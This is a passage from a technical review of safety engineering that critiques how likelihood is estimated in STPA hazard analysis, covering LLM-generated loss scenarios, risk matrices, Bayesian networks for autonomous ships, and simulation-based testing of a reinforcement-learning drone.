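Of the 50 loss scenarios, 49 were correct, a precision of 98%. Nobody can calculate the recall from this experiment, because Raeisdanaei and colleagues had no complete list of scenarios to compare with. They estimate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 320 loss scenarios. For a system of that size, 49 correct scenarios would give a recall of about 15%, or less if some were duplicates.

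Even the precision figure is doubtful. The prompt included hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios dealt with those hazards. One concerned a communication error that stopped a satellite from collecting data. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, although Raeisdanaei and colleagues had defined a scenario as incorrect if it did not concern the system or its environment. If none of the 22 was relevant to the aircraft's brakes, only 27 scenarios would count as correct.

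Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured recall, but for an earlier stage of STPA. They asked language models to list the sensors, actuators and controllers described in 100 patents, and checked the answers against a reference list. A single query found 65.6% of the components on average. Pooling the answers to four differently worded queries raised this to 92.1%.

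The improvement is large, but smaller than it would be if every query had the same independent chance of finding each component. One query missed 34.4%, so four should then have missed

0.344⁴ ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4%. They actually missed 7.9%, more than five times as many. Some components are evidently hard to find however one words the question, and asking again helps less with those. A missed sensor matters because the analyst then loses every scenario that involves it.

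Chen and Fleming also assume that the document contains all the relevant information. That assumption is reasonable for listing the parts in a patent, but a loss scenario often depends on something the designers left out. For example, a model could have extracted every word of the Mars Polar Lander's software requirements and still missed the cause of the crash.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, try to prevent omissions with a tool that creates a blank for every combination of controller, control action and type of UCA. The model must fill each blank with either a UCA or an explanation of why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 UCAs per system.

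Tetteh and colleagues call this "completeness by construction", but the completeness covers only the combinations on the form. A language model writes the control structure first, and if it leaves out a controller, the form has no blanks for that controller. A single blank may also be too few for an action that is dangerous in several contexts. The tool goes from UCAs to safety constraints without writing loss scenarios, so its output can't be used to judge how well a model finds the causes of UCAs.

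The measured repeatability also depended on how items were matched. Comparing lists by their identifiers could make two models appear to disagree completely because they had given the same controllers different names. Matching items by shared words was better but still missed many paraphrases. Matching by meaning raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points for losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints. The choice of matching rule could also greatly change the recall figure when a model's scenarios are compared with an expert's.

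### The risk outside the list

Two separate analyses of the same system can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 100. The teams found 70 between them, so about 30 are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same difficult scenarios, as Chen and Fleming's queries seem to have done.

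Knowing the number of missing scenarios would still not reveal how much risk they carry. For any system,

P(loss) = P(loss through a listed scenario) + P(loss through unlisted scenarios only).

Suppose analysts find 99 of a system's 100 scenarios and correctly estimate that together these cause a loss on one flight in 10,000. The scenario they missed causes a loss on one flight in 1,000. If the two kinds of loss never occur on the same flight, the true rate is 11 flights in 10,000. The analysts have found 99% of the scenarios but only about 9% of the risk, and better estimates for the 99 would not bring them closer to the true rate.

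## Likelihood from expert judgement

Once analysts have listed the scenarios, someone has to estimate how likely each one is. A new kind of system has no accident record, so the estimate usually comes from people who know the technology. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), argues that they cannot estimate likelihood well, calling it "impossible to predict with any accuracy".

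Her main reason is that records describe the past. Engineers usually build a new system because the old ones no longer meet the need, so the new one has different software and technology, and often a different job. Even if the design never changes, people will almost always change how and where they use it, so a failure rate measured under one operational profile may be wrong under the next.

### The risk matrix

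Leveson directs her criticism at the risk matrix, a grid on which assessors place each event by its severity and its likelihood. The cell where the two meet gives the level of risk. This is the grid in the US military's MIL-STD-882E, without its extra row for hazards that engineers have eliminated:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
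| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level depends heavily on the likelihood rating. If assessors rate a catastrophic event as improbable, its risk is medium, the same as for a marginal event with that rating. One step up in likelihood raises the catastrophic event's risk to serious, and two steps raise it to high.

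Leveson also cites a finding by the risk analyst Anthony Cox that matrices can lead to worse decisions than chance when severe events are rare and mild ones common. The grid above, for example, gives the same medium rating to an improbable catastrophe, a remote critical event, an occasional marginal event and a frequent negligible one, so assessors cannot tell from it which to deal with first.

The categories are also coarse. If one covers everything from one flight in a thousand to one in a million, two events in it could differ a thousandfold in likelihood. Analysts also can't add up the entries, so 50 separate "improbable" events look no worse than one.

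Leveson also questions how people choose the categories. Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, she points out that people often judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can think of a cause. They call the event unlikely if no cause comes to mind, and they tend to stop looking once they find one, even if it is weak. She knows of no scientific test of the matrix's accuracy, and says that the few tests of probabilistic risk analysis, a more fully quantitative method, gave poor results.

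### The Black Hawk and the naval vessel

Leveson's evidence comes from two defence projects, in which she and her colleagues applied STPA and compared the results with the official risk assessment.

The official assessment of an upgrade to the Black Hawk helicopter, completed by the manufacturer Sikorsky in 2012, rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. It based the low likelihood on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Duplicate hardware protects against parts that wear out at random, but every copy shares the same design errors. Rigorous development does not correct flawed requirements, which cause most software-related accidents.

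The assessors also gave relatively low likelihoods to the loss of heading information, aircraft health information and communications. They considered these losses one at a time and assumed that the pilots would respond correctly to each. A crew flying in poor visibility might cope with one of them but not with two or three together. Leveson mentions the 1994 friendly-fire accident, in which communication broke down between a Black Hawk crew, the controllers in a radar aircraft and the pilots of F-15 fighters. The STPA analysis included that combination, but the official matrix, drawn up 18 years after the accident, did not.

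A single accident does not show that an event is likely, since rare events sometimes happen. The omission is the stronger objection, because nobody can rate a combination that is not on the list. Leveson also says that her team used STPA to find "relatively likely" scenarios for every failure that the assessors had dismissed as improbable. "Relatively likely" is still an expert's judgement, but a better informed one, because her team had written out the causes first.

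The other project was the software-based positioning system of a new naval vessel. The vessel entered service based on the official assessment, and those responsible ignored the STPA analysis. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, causing extensive damage. Leveson says that the accident "sounds like" one of the STPA scenarios. This match is looser than that between the Rolls-Royce engine analysis and the later shutdowns, and she does not report how likely the official assessment had rated such a collision. The case is good evidence that the STPA findings deserved attention, but weaker evidence about how well anyone can rate likelihood.

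### Ranking scenarios by the strength of their controls

Leveson would keep the matrix but change what goes into it. Assessors should rate hazards instead of component failures, and they should replace likelihood with the strength of the controls that engineers could apply to each cause. Her example of a scale has four steps, from strongest to weakest:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause, with high assurance.
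2. Designers can make the cause rarer or keep it under control.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause when it occurs and limit its effects.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

In one of Leveson's Black Hawk scenarios, for example, the crew do not press the pedals far enough to counter the twisting force of the main rotor, and the helicopter goes out of control and hits something. The crew do not know that they are pressing too lightly. Leveson lists five possible reasons and suggests controls for them, but does not score them. The scores below are one reasonable reading of her scale.

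| Why the crew do not know | Suggested control | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The instruments malfunction in poor visibility | Redundant, fault-tolerant instruments | 2 |
| The instruments work but show too little | Better interface design | 2 |
| The crew misunderstand how the flight controls will respond | Interface design and training | 2, or 4 with training alone |
| The crew are confused about the automation's current mode | System design and clearer feedback | 2 or 3 |
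| Feedback from the controls is wrong or insufficient | System design and better feedback | 2 |

The result shows a designer that, if the budget covers only a training course, the crew's misunderstanding of the flight controls is the weakest point. The scale also works early in a project, before there is a finished design to measure, and it applies in the same way to software, hardware and people.

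The method gives a scenario five scores, and Leveson does not say how to get a single score from them. An assessor could take the worst or the average. Leveson accepts that the scale may be too simple and suggests rating how thoroughly each control works, or giving credit for combinations such as a design feature backed by training.

A more serious limitation is that the scale leaves out how often the cause arises. Suppose one cause arises on one flight in 10 and a design feature stops 99% of the resulting accidents, which leaves one accident in 1,000 flights. Another cause arises on one flight in 100,000 and training prevents half of the resulting accidents, which leaves one in 200,000 flights. The first cause scores 2 and the second scores 4, so the scale ranks the second as more likely, although the first leads to 200 times as many accidents.

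Leveson acknowledges the assumption that stronger controls will affect how often the hazard occurs. She defends it as better than applying old hardware failure rates to new systems and either ignoring all other causes or inventing probabilities for them. The comparison is fair, but she offers no data on whether scenarios with high scores have happened more often. A team can use the scale to decide where to put its effort, but a regulator cannot use it to estimate how many accidents will occur.

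A ranking is enough for some decisions. In an earlier NASA project, Leveson's team compared hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions, none of which had any history. Experts rated how difficult, costly and effective the measures against each hazard would be, and a program combined these ratings with severity to rank the designs. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised, applies the same idea to replace the military matrix. It uses the effectiveness of the controls as a proxy for probability and offers one version that rates scenarios and another that rates hazards.

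### Why others still want numbers

Engineers seeking approval for a new system often have to compare its risks in a form the approving body accepts. The International Maritime Organization favours quantitative methods in its safety assessment procedure because they allow engineers to compare the cost of a safety measure with its benefit, according to *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships* (Chaal, BahooToroody and colleagues, 2022). In Finland, a company that wants a permit to pilot ships remotely must present a detailed risk management strategy, according to *Risk analysis methodology using STPA-based Bayesian network* (Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues, 2023).

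The other argument is that a team unable to fix every finding at once will rank them somehow. If it does so informally, nobody else can check the reasoning, whereas critics can at least dispute an explicit number.

Both arguments show that people will make comparisons anyway, but not that the numbers are accurate, so there is reason to ask how much a given set of numbers can support.

### Ranking 318 unsafe control actions for air taxis

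*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric air taxis that take off and land vertically. The team used STPA to identify 318 unsafe control actions, and their ranking method classed 110 of these as high priority.

Organisations including the regulator, the air traffic service and an air taxi company first ranked 20 grades of loss by severity, from 20 points for the death of everyone involved to 1 point for a minor disruption to the flight's mission. Each unsafe control action (UCA) received the points of the worst loss it could lead to.

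The analysts then multiplied severity by a "controller impact factor", which depends on who issues the command. The factor is 6 for the regulator, at the top of the control structure, and 1 for the aircraft's commander, at the bottom. The regulator's factor is higher because its mistakes can affect every operator and every flight rather than a single aircraft.

This factor can outweigh severity. In one published example, the commander asks to land too late while descending towards a busy aerodrome in poor visibility. The worst outcome is the death of everyone involved, so the score is 20 × 1 = 20. In another, the regulator issues a certificate late and an aircraft cannot make its scheduled flight. Nobody is hurt, but the score is 12 × 6 = 72. El Badaoui and colleagues concede that using one factor per controller may misrepresent the influence of particular commands, and they suggest rating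 each command separately in future.

For the other half of the ranking, aviation experts rated each UCA from 1 to 3 on how much it would disrupt operations, how critical it was, how hard it would be to detect and how many other organisations it would affect. They scored the fifth criterion, likelihood, as 0 if existing regulations covered the UCA and it was unlikely to occur, and as 1 if regulations did not cover it and it was likely. El Badaoui and colleagues state that this is not a probability in the usual sense. Neither value fits a UCA that regulations cover but people often commit anyway. Nine of the ten published examples scored 1, so the criterion did little to separate them.

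The analysts combined the five ratings by rescaling each criterion so that the lowest rating in the set became 0 and the highest became 1, then adding the results. A UCA's score therefore depends on the other UCAs in the list. In the paper's small demonstration with three UCAs, two tie at 3.5 points, and the lowest rating for criticality is 2. Adding a fourth UCA with a criticality of 1, and other ratings within the existing ranges, would raise one of the tied pair to 4.0 and leave the other at 3.5, even though neither had changed. With 318 UCAs, every rating from 1 to 3 probably appears, so the problem mainly affects short lists.

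The next step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random changes to the inputs. The inputs here were the experts' ratings, whereas a Monte Carlo study of an aircraft might vary wind and traffic and count crashes. The program multiplied each rating by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, ranked the UCAs again, and repeated this 1,000 times. The final expert score combined a UCA's average rank with how much its rank varied.

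The simulation shows whether small changes in the ratings would alter the ranking, which is useful when two UCAs are nearly tied. It seems unlikely to make the experts' judgements less subjective, although El Badaoui and colleagues say it does. It varies a rating of 3 only between 2.7 and 3.3, while two experts could easily differ by a whole point. A likelihood of 0 stays at 0 in all 1,000 runs because each rating varies in proportion to its size. Running the program 100 times longer would make the reported confidence interval ten times narrower without adding any information about air taxis.

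The paper's better evidence of subjectivity is that two experts ranked two of the UCAs in opposite orders. In one UCA, an aerodrome fails to keep arriving aircraft out of a full holding area. In the other, an operator gets an aircraft's weight and balance wrong. Repeating the ranking with each expert's real ratings would show how much the list of 110 depends on which experts the analysts asked.

A colour-coded grid then combined the expert scores with the severity and impact scores. The organisations involved found the grid useful for communication and early decisions. It gives them an agreed starting point, but nobody has tested whether the 110 UCAs carry more of the risk than the other 208. The analysts also ranked the UCAs before looking for their loss scenarios, so the experts rated likelihood without a list of causes. Chaal and colleagues argue for the opposite order, because a cause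 that looks minor may produce several UCAs.

### Turning scenarios into a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can combine estimates for separate causes into the probability of an accident. Each node in the network stands for an event or condition, and arrows run from causes to effects. A node with no arrows into it has a single probability. Every other node has a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for each combination of its direct causes.

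The results of STPA fit this format well because each step identifies causes of what the previous step found. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues convert the results for an autonomous ship that follows a planned route but changes it to avoid obstacles. The hazard, coming too close to an obstacle, becomes the final node. The UCAs, such as a change of route that would bring an obstacle inside the ship's safety zone, become the nodes that lead to it. Each loss scenario becomes a node leading to a UCA, and the causes of the scenarios form the outermost layer.

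The analyst still has to decide where the arrows go. In one scenario, an iceberg is misclassified as a cargo ship, which is dangerous because the guidance system then predicts that the iceberg will move out of the way. Utne and colleagues therefore draw the arrow from "obstacle classification" to "prediction of obstacle intention" rather than straight to the UCA. Heavy traffic makes three of the scenarios more likely, so they draw it as a single node with three arrows. This avoids the double counting that occurs when analysts add up scenarios with a shared cause, but only if the analyst has noticed the shared cause and included it.

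Utne and colleagues stop before filling in the probabilities, which is where most of the difficulty lies. A table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no cause, so a node with 10 causes needs 1,024 entries. Few experts could answer that many questions sensibly. Analysts usually take a shortcut called a noisy-OR gate, which needs only one number per cause: the probability *p* that this cause would produce the effect on its own. If several causes are present, the probability of the effect is

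1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

In Basnet and colleagues' model of remote pilotage, this shortcut reduced the table entries from about 4.2 million to 354. If every *p* is 1, the gate becomes a plain OR, and any one cause is certain to produce the effect.

The remaining numbers can come from failure records, incident reports, experts or simulated runs. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas (2026), in *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, object that networks built from STPA often rely heavily on expert judgement. They prefer to develop a fault tree alongside STPA, which makes it easier to trace each failure back to a control problem. However, a fault tree also needs data to estimate the probabilities of its basic events.

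Chaal and colleagues took most of their probabilities from published failure rates. They modelled the seawater cooling system of a ship with no crew on board, where the hazard is that too little water flows. They found seven UCAs and nine causal scenarios, and connected them with plain OR gates. To convert an hourly failure rate λ into a probability over *t* hours, they used

*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

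The software estimate used a general rate of one error in 100,000 hours, from a 2006 source, which gives a probability of about 8.4% over a year of 8,760 hours. In the model, the hazard had a yearly probability of 33% when the ship's safety measures were left unspecified. One package of measures, which included software testing and a backup control module on shore, reduced this to 18%, while an alternative package reduced it only to 31%.

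The software error rate is the kind of number that Leveson distrusts. One of the scenarios is a design flaw that makes the controller misread correct sensor data, and such a flaw is in the program from the start rather than appearing at random during operation. The result also depends heavily on the chosen rate. Under the study's OR rule, a software error rate ten times lower would reduce the yearly probability of the hazard from 33% to about 23%, and a rate ten times higher would raise it to about 78%.

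### Changing one expert's number

Basnet and colleagues relied more on experts because remote pilotage was still under development and had no operating data. In remote pilotage, a pilot on shore guides a ship through a narrow or busy channel over a data link. Their STPA produced 23 UCAs and 279 scenarios, which they grouped into 33 causes. They took equipment failure rates from a year of ordinary pilotage in Finland. For 23 other causes, such as language problems and poor data, people involved in developing remote pilotage chose from four frequencies: once in 500, 100, 50 or 10 pilotages.

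Three nodes from this model are enough to show the calculation.

| Node | Probability | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's data on the ship's motion are faulty | 0.10 per pilotage | Experts |
| The ship comes too close to another object or the seabed | 1 if the data are faulty, otherwise 0 | OR rule |
| The ship has a collision or contact | 0.5385 if it comes too close, otherwise 0 | Incident reports |

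The probability of a collision or contact by this route is

0.10 × 1 × 0.5385 ≈ 0.054,

or about 54 in 1,000 pilotages. Now suppose that the experts had chosen the next frequency down, once in 50 instead of once in 10. The result would be 0.02 × 1 × 0.5385 ≈ 0.011, or about 11 in 1,000. One step on the experts' scale changes the answer by a factor of five.

Basnet and colleagues tested their model by raising and lowering each input by 10%, which changed the results by less than 4%. But 10% is far less than the disagreement they should have tested for, since even the smallest step on the scale doubles the value.

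In the full model, the same one-step change has less effect because the other causes remain. It lowers the probability of a collision or contact from about 22% to about 19% per pilotage. The change has much more effect when someone uses the network to infer the cause of an event. If a ship has come too close to something, the probability that its data were faulty is 25% with the original figures and about 6% after the change.

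The total probability is a bigger problem than any single input. A probability of 22% would mean about 220 collisions or contacts in 1,000 pilotages, and the model also predicts deaths in about 14 of them. No port would tolerate that, and it is hard to believe remote pilotage would be so dangerous. Basnet and colleagues rate the model's uncertainty as medium but do not discuss whether the 22% figure is plausible.

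Much of the problem comes from the OR rule, which did not come from the experts' estimates. In the model, the chance of the ship coming too close to something is 40.7%, which is the chance that at least one of the 33 causes is present. This means that if the pilot is stressed or tired, the ship is certain to come too close. If each cause had this effect only one time in ten, the chance of coming too close would fall to about 5% and the chance of a collision or contact to about 3%.

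The scale adds to the problem because its lowest option is once in 500. Even if the experts had chosen that option for every cause, the model would still predict a collision or contact in about 2% of pilotages. The figure of 0.5385 is probably too high as well. It matches 7 cases out of 13 and comes from incident reports, which people are more likely to file when a close approach ends badly. However, Basnet and colleagues simplified the noisy-OR method by setting the probability of unlisted causes to zero, which lowers the estimate.

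The experts ranked the causes in nearly the same order, with an agreement score of 0.956, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score measures only agreement on order, so it would be the same if every expert had overestimated the likelihood of every cause tenfold.

A team with limited money needs to know how the causes rank, and a model with an implausible total might still rank them correctly. This model's ranking, however, largely repeats the order of the experts' estimates, because every cause passes through the same OR rule. The causes with the most influence on loss of life are faulty data on the ship's motion, language problems and a lack of skill among the crew. The experts also gave these three the highest probabilities (0.10, 0.10 and 0.075).

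## Likelihood from simulated trajectories

Engineers who have a working controller can run it in a simulator and count how often it goes wrong, instead of relying on experts' estimates. They can also simulate situations that are too dangerous or too rare to test with a real vehicle. The count measures only how that controller behaves under the simulated conditions.

### From a scenario to a count

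A loss scenario is written in words and must be turned into numbers before it can be simulated. *A Practical Methodology for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Nakashima, 2024) does this using three levels of detail taken from the testing of automated cars. A functional scenario is the description itself, such as "another ship appears late and comes too close". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as 8 to 12 knots for the other ship's speed. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, so a simulator can run it.

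The analyst runs the controller on many concrete scenarios and records the trajectories. The analyst then labels each trajectory with the hazard it reached, if any, and the unsafe control action (UCA) that led to it. If a loss scenario occurs in *k* of *n* runs under fixed conditions, its estimated likelihood is *k*/*n* per run under those conditions.

In *Risk Analysis of Scenarios based on STAMP/STPA Using Statistical Model Checking*, Tsuji, Takai and colleagues (2020) simulated a railway level crossing to estimate how likely its loss scenarios were. They rewrote the control structure as automata (simple models that move between a fixed list of states) and added automata to detect each loss scenario. A program then estimated the probabilities from repeated random runs.

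| Loss scenario | Probability (95% interval) | Assumed severity |
|---|---|---|
| The controller confuses two routes, and the alarm keeps ringing | 0.49% to 0.69% | 2 |
| The controller concludes that a train has reversed and stops the alarm, so a train crosses with the barriers up | 0.60% to 0.80% | 3 |
| The controller misses a second train close behind the first, which crosses with the barriers up | 0% to 0.20% | 3 |

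Tsuji and colleagues multiplied probability by severity and ranked the reversed-train scenario first. Its probability interval overlaps that of the confused-routes scenario, so the ranking depends largely on the severity grades. They assumed both these grades and how often trains run.

An exhaustive check of the model confirmed that the missed-train scenario cannot occur. Its interval still extends to 0.20% because a limited number of runs without an event cannot rule out a low rate.

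Labelling was easy here because Tsuji and colleagues wrote the controller model themselves. Unlike a neural network, the model stores the controller's beliefs about the trains in named variables, so a program can detect when a belief becomes false.

### Splitting a learned controller into phases

A conventional drone has separate software for perception, path planning and motor control, so an analyst can draw the commands that pass between them. The learned controllers that RL-STPA covers go directly from sensor readings to actions, and there are far too many combinations of reading and action for an analyst to examine them all.

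Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into phases and treat each phase as a subtask to analyse. They train the network on the whole mission, because training the phases separately could lose strategies that balance several goals, and then test it on one phase at a time. Analysts can find the phases by following the mission in order, by grouping states in which the network's internal activity is similar, or by asking experts. For their delivery drone, they found three phases:

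1. Takeoff and flight towards the destination
2. Obstacle avoidance
3. Descent and landing

"Obstacle avoidance" then takes the place of a control action in the STPA tables. This makes the analysis manageable, but the results for separate phases do not simply multiply to give a result for the mission. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ stand for success in each phase, then

P(mission succeeds) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × P(S₃ given S₁ and S₂).

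An isolated test of obstacle avoidance starts the drone from a position that the tester chooses. The first phase of a real delivery determines the speed and angle at which the drone reaches the trees. Suppose the drone avoids a tree in 95% of runs from the standard start but in only 80% of fast approaches. If half of its real approaches are fast and the rest resemble the standard start, it will avoid the tree in 87.5% of them overall.

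The next step is to disturb the drone during each phase. RL-STPA specifies these ranges:

| Part of the system | Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.5 |
| Sensors | Blocked field of view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensors | Delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Actuators | Slow response | 0 to 5 time steps |
| Actuators | Random noise | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.5 |
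| Surroundings | Wind | 0 to 40 mph (about 18 m/s) |
| Surroundings | Fog density | 0 to 1 |

Moving obstacles are another option. The sensor and actuator disturbances match causes that an STPA analyst would look for in the feedback and control paths, so a tester could use these disturbances to simulate many ordinary loss scenarios.

Senczyszyn and colleagues propose a grid search, which tests combinations of chosen values. Five values for each of the seven disturbances in the table would give 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, and running each 20 times would take more than 1.5 million flights. They acknowledge that a thorough search takes a lot of computation. Their published drone results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees.

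### The drone among the trees

The simulated drone is based on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter, and has GPS, motion sensors and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver its package within half a metre of the target. Senczyszyn and colleagues list four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission. They identify three hazards:

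- **H-1:** The drone comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation.
- **H-2:** The drone does not reach its destination.
- **H-3:** The drone does not recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

They trained the network for 20 million time steps and then wrote four UCAs for obstacle avoidance.

| UCA | What the network does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Does not avoid a critical obstacle as the drone approaches it | H-1 |
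| UCA-2 | Makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle | H-3 |
| UCA-3 | Starts to avoid the obstacle too late | H-1 |
| UCA-4 | Does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough to keep a safe distance | H-1 |

In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from the obstacle and had to reach a point the same distance beyond it. Senczyszyn and colleagues plotted 20 rollouts for each of three conditions: a single tree in calm air, a cluster of three trees in calm air, and a single tree in medium wind. They also reported success rates at five wind speeds.

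| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 runs (90%). In medium wind, 9 metres per second, it succeeded in 11 of 20. The failure rate rises from 5% to 45% between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, but there are no results in between to show where it rises most sharply.

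Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the network is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, but their results don't support that limit. A drone that fails at 5% of trees, independently each time, would have about a 40% chance of failing at least once while passing ten trees.

Even in calm air, the drone violated the minimum separation in at least one of 20 flights past a single tree, although all 20 flights succeeded. Senczyszyn and colleagues say this did not lead to a loss scenario, apparently meaning that no loss followed. But the violation is hazard H-1, which still needs a loss scenario to explain it. They do not report how many flights came too close, so the likelihood of H-1 in these flights could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

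The slides for an earlier presentation, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), describe the results differently. They state that the drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline condition, and they give the 55% success rate for "heavy wind", whereas the paper gives 55% for medium wind and 40% for heavy wind.

### Attributing failures to unsafe actions

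Senczyszyn and colleagues inspected the plotted trajectories to find out which UCA was responsible. They attributed the failures among three trees to UCA-4, avoidance that is too weak. They also attributed the medium-wind failures mainly to UCA-4, but found both weak and overly strong avoidance there. UCA-4 as written covers only weak avoidance, so overly strong avoidance would need its own UCA, probably linked to H-3.

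Inspection is also a poor way to tell weak avoidance from late avoidance, because both can bring the drone equally close to the tree. A written rule would help. Suppose the drone must move half a metre sideways to clear a tree, and its greatest sideways acceleration is 4 metres per second squared. The manoeuvre takes at least

√(2 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.5 seconds,

during which a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres. If it starts to turn less than 2.5 metres from the tree, it is too late, which is UCA-3. If it starts earlier and still comes too close, the turn was too weak, which is UCA-4. If it never turns, the failure is UCA-1. A program could apply this rule to every trajectory, although wind would make the calculation more complicated.

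UCA-2 could not occur in these tests because there was always an obstacle. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) propose a rule that would prevent this kind of gap in testing. They list possible malfunctions, derived partly from the UCAs, and define a "hazard region" for each within the range of test conditions. Every region must receive a minimum number of tests. For the drone, that would mean including flights with no obstacle.

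The drone study only partly achieves RL-STPA's aim of quantifying likelihood and severity. It reports success rates under chosen conditions and identifies the UCA that seemed mainly responsible for failures. It penalizes flying too close to an obstacle but doesn't give a severity figure for each UCA.

Counting the UCAs would bring the study closer to its aim. Suppose that, of the nine failures in the 20 medium-wind runs, six came from weak avoidance, two from late avoidance and one from no avoidance. The estimated likelihoods would be 30%, 10% and 5% per encounter in that wind. With so few runs, these estimates would be very uncertain. A rate for real deliveries would also require knowing how often each wind speed occurs.

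A loss scenario must also explain why the network avoids trees too weakly, which the UCA does not. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the network had too little exposure in training to disturbances such as wind. According to the slides, the success rate rose from 55% to 95% after they added wind to the training. This is better evidence about the cause than the trajectories alone, because they changed the suspected cause and the result changed.

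However, some of the improvement may have come from the extra practice or a change in the reward, rather than from the wind. According to the paper, the new training added 3 million time steps at each wind level, and the developers changed the reward to penalise close passes. Training a second copy in calm air, with the same number of extra steps and the same new reward, would show how much of the improvement came from the wind.

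### Labelling thousands of trajectories

One person can inspect 60 trajectories, but a large simulation produces thousands. Robotics researchers have started to inspect them with AI models that can interpret video.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) is about robots whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A Gemini model classifies each failed rollout from its video into one of ten failure modes, such as failing to grasp the object, putting it in the wrong place or getting stuck. It then uses a slowed clip to identify the frame in which the mistake that caused the failure first becomes apparent. This frame is useful for STPA because a UCA comes before the hazard it causes, and the last frame may show only the result.

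These ten failure modes leave out the cause, so a misjudged position and a late gripper would both count as a failed grasp.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, ask for causes and do not fix the list of failure modes in advance. Their method has three stages:

1. A model receives selected frames from before and after the failure and writes an explanation of the cause.
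2. A second model sorts the explanations into groups and gives each group a name and description.
3. The second model assigns each trajectory to a group, or marks it as an outlier if none fits.

The outliers are valuable because some of them may belong to loss scenarios that the analysts have missed.

Gupta and colleagues tested the explanations on videos of robots doing kitchen tasks, for which experts had already recorded the reasons for failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations matched the experts' in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of the real ones, as judged by a language model. Newer models may do better, but at these rates labelling errors matter for estimates of likelihood.

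Suppose 90 of 100 failures have one cause and 10 have another, and a labeller identifies either cause correctly 76% of the time. The number it assigns to the rarer cause will be about

(10 × 0.76) + (90 × 0.24) ≈ 29,

almost three times the true number. Running more simulations would not correct this. An analyst could check a random sample by hand, measure how often the labeller confuses the two causes and adjust the counts.

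Gupta and colleagues report each group's frequency as a share of the failures, because their data contain no successful runs. The likelihood per run is that share multiplied by the overall failure rate, which a collection of crash videos alone cannot provide. If 20% of runs fail and dropped objects account for 30% of the failures, the robot drops an object in 6% of runs.

Labels from a simulator can be more reliable than labels from video because the simulator can record the true state of the world, the sensor readings, the controller's commands and the movements that follow, and a program can compare these records. If the drone's lidar showed a clear path when there was a tree ahead, the failure belongs under unsafe feedback. If the controller sent a strong turn command and the motors did not respond, the failure belongs under the control path. The controller's decisions need to be explained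 only when it had correct information and still gave a bad command.

### Two ships on crossing courses

The drone results leave gaps between the tested wind speeds. Nakashima fills such gaps with a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's results for untested settings.

The study starts from an STPA scenario in which sensors detect another ship late, in calm water on the open ocean, and the two ships come too close. Nakashima varied the other ship's speed, from 8 to 12 knots, and the angle at which it appears, from 67.5 to 168.75 degrees. In every run, the ships were on course to collide at a point one nautical mile ahead of the autonomous ship, which had to give way. At its top speed of 12 knots, the autonomous ship would reach that point in five minutes.

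Nakashima ran 200 simulations, choosing the settings with a Sobol sequence, which spreads them more evenly than random sampling. The result of each run was the distance between the ships. The safety criterion was 100 metres, slightly less than the ships' length of 106 metres.

Nakashima then fitted a Gaussian process to these distances. A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings give similar results, and it learns from the data how quickly the results change with each setting. For any speed and angle, it gives a predicted distance μ and a standard deviation σ, which is usually larger where there are few runs nearby. Nakashima's requirement was that the lower 0.5 percentile of the prediction stay above 100 metres. For a normal distribution this means

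μ − 2.58σ > 100 metres.

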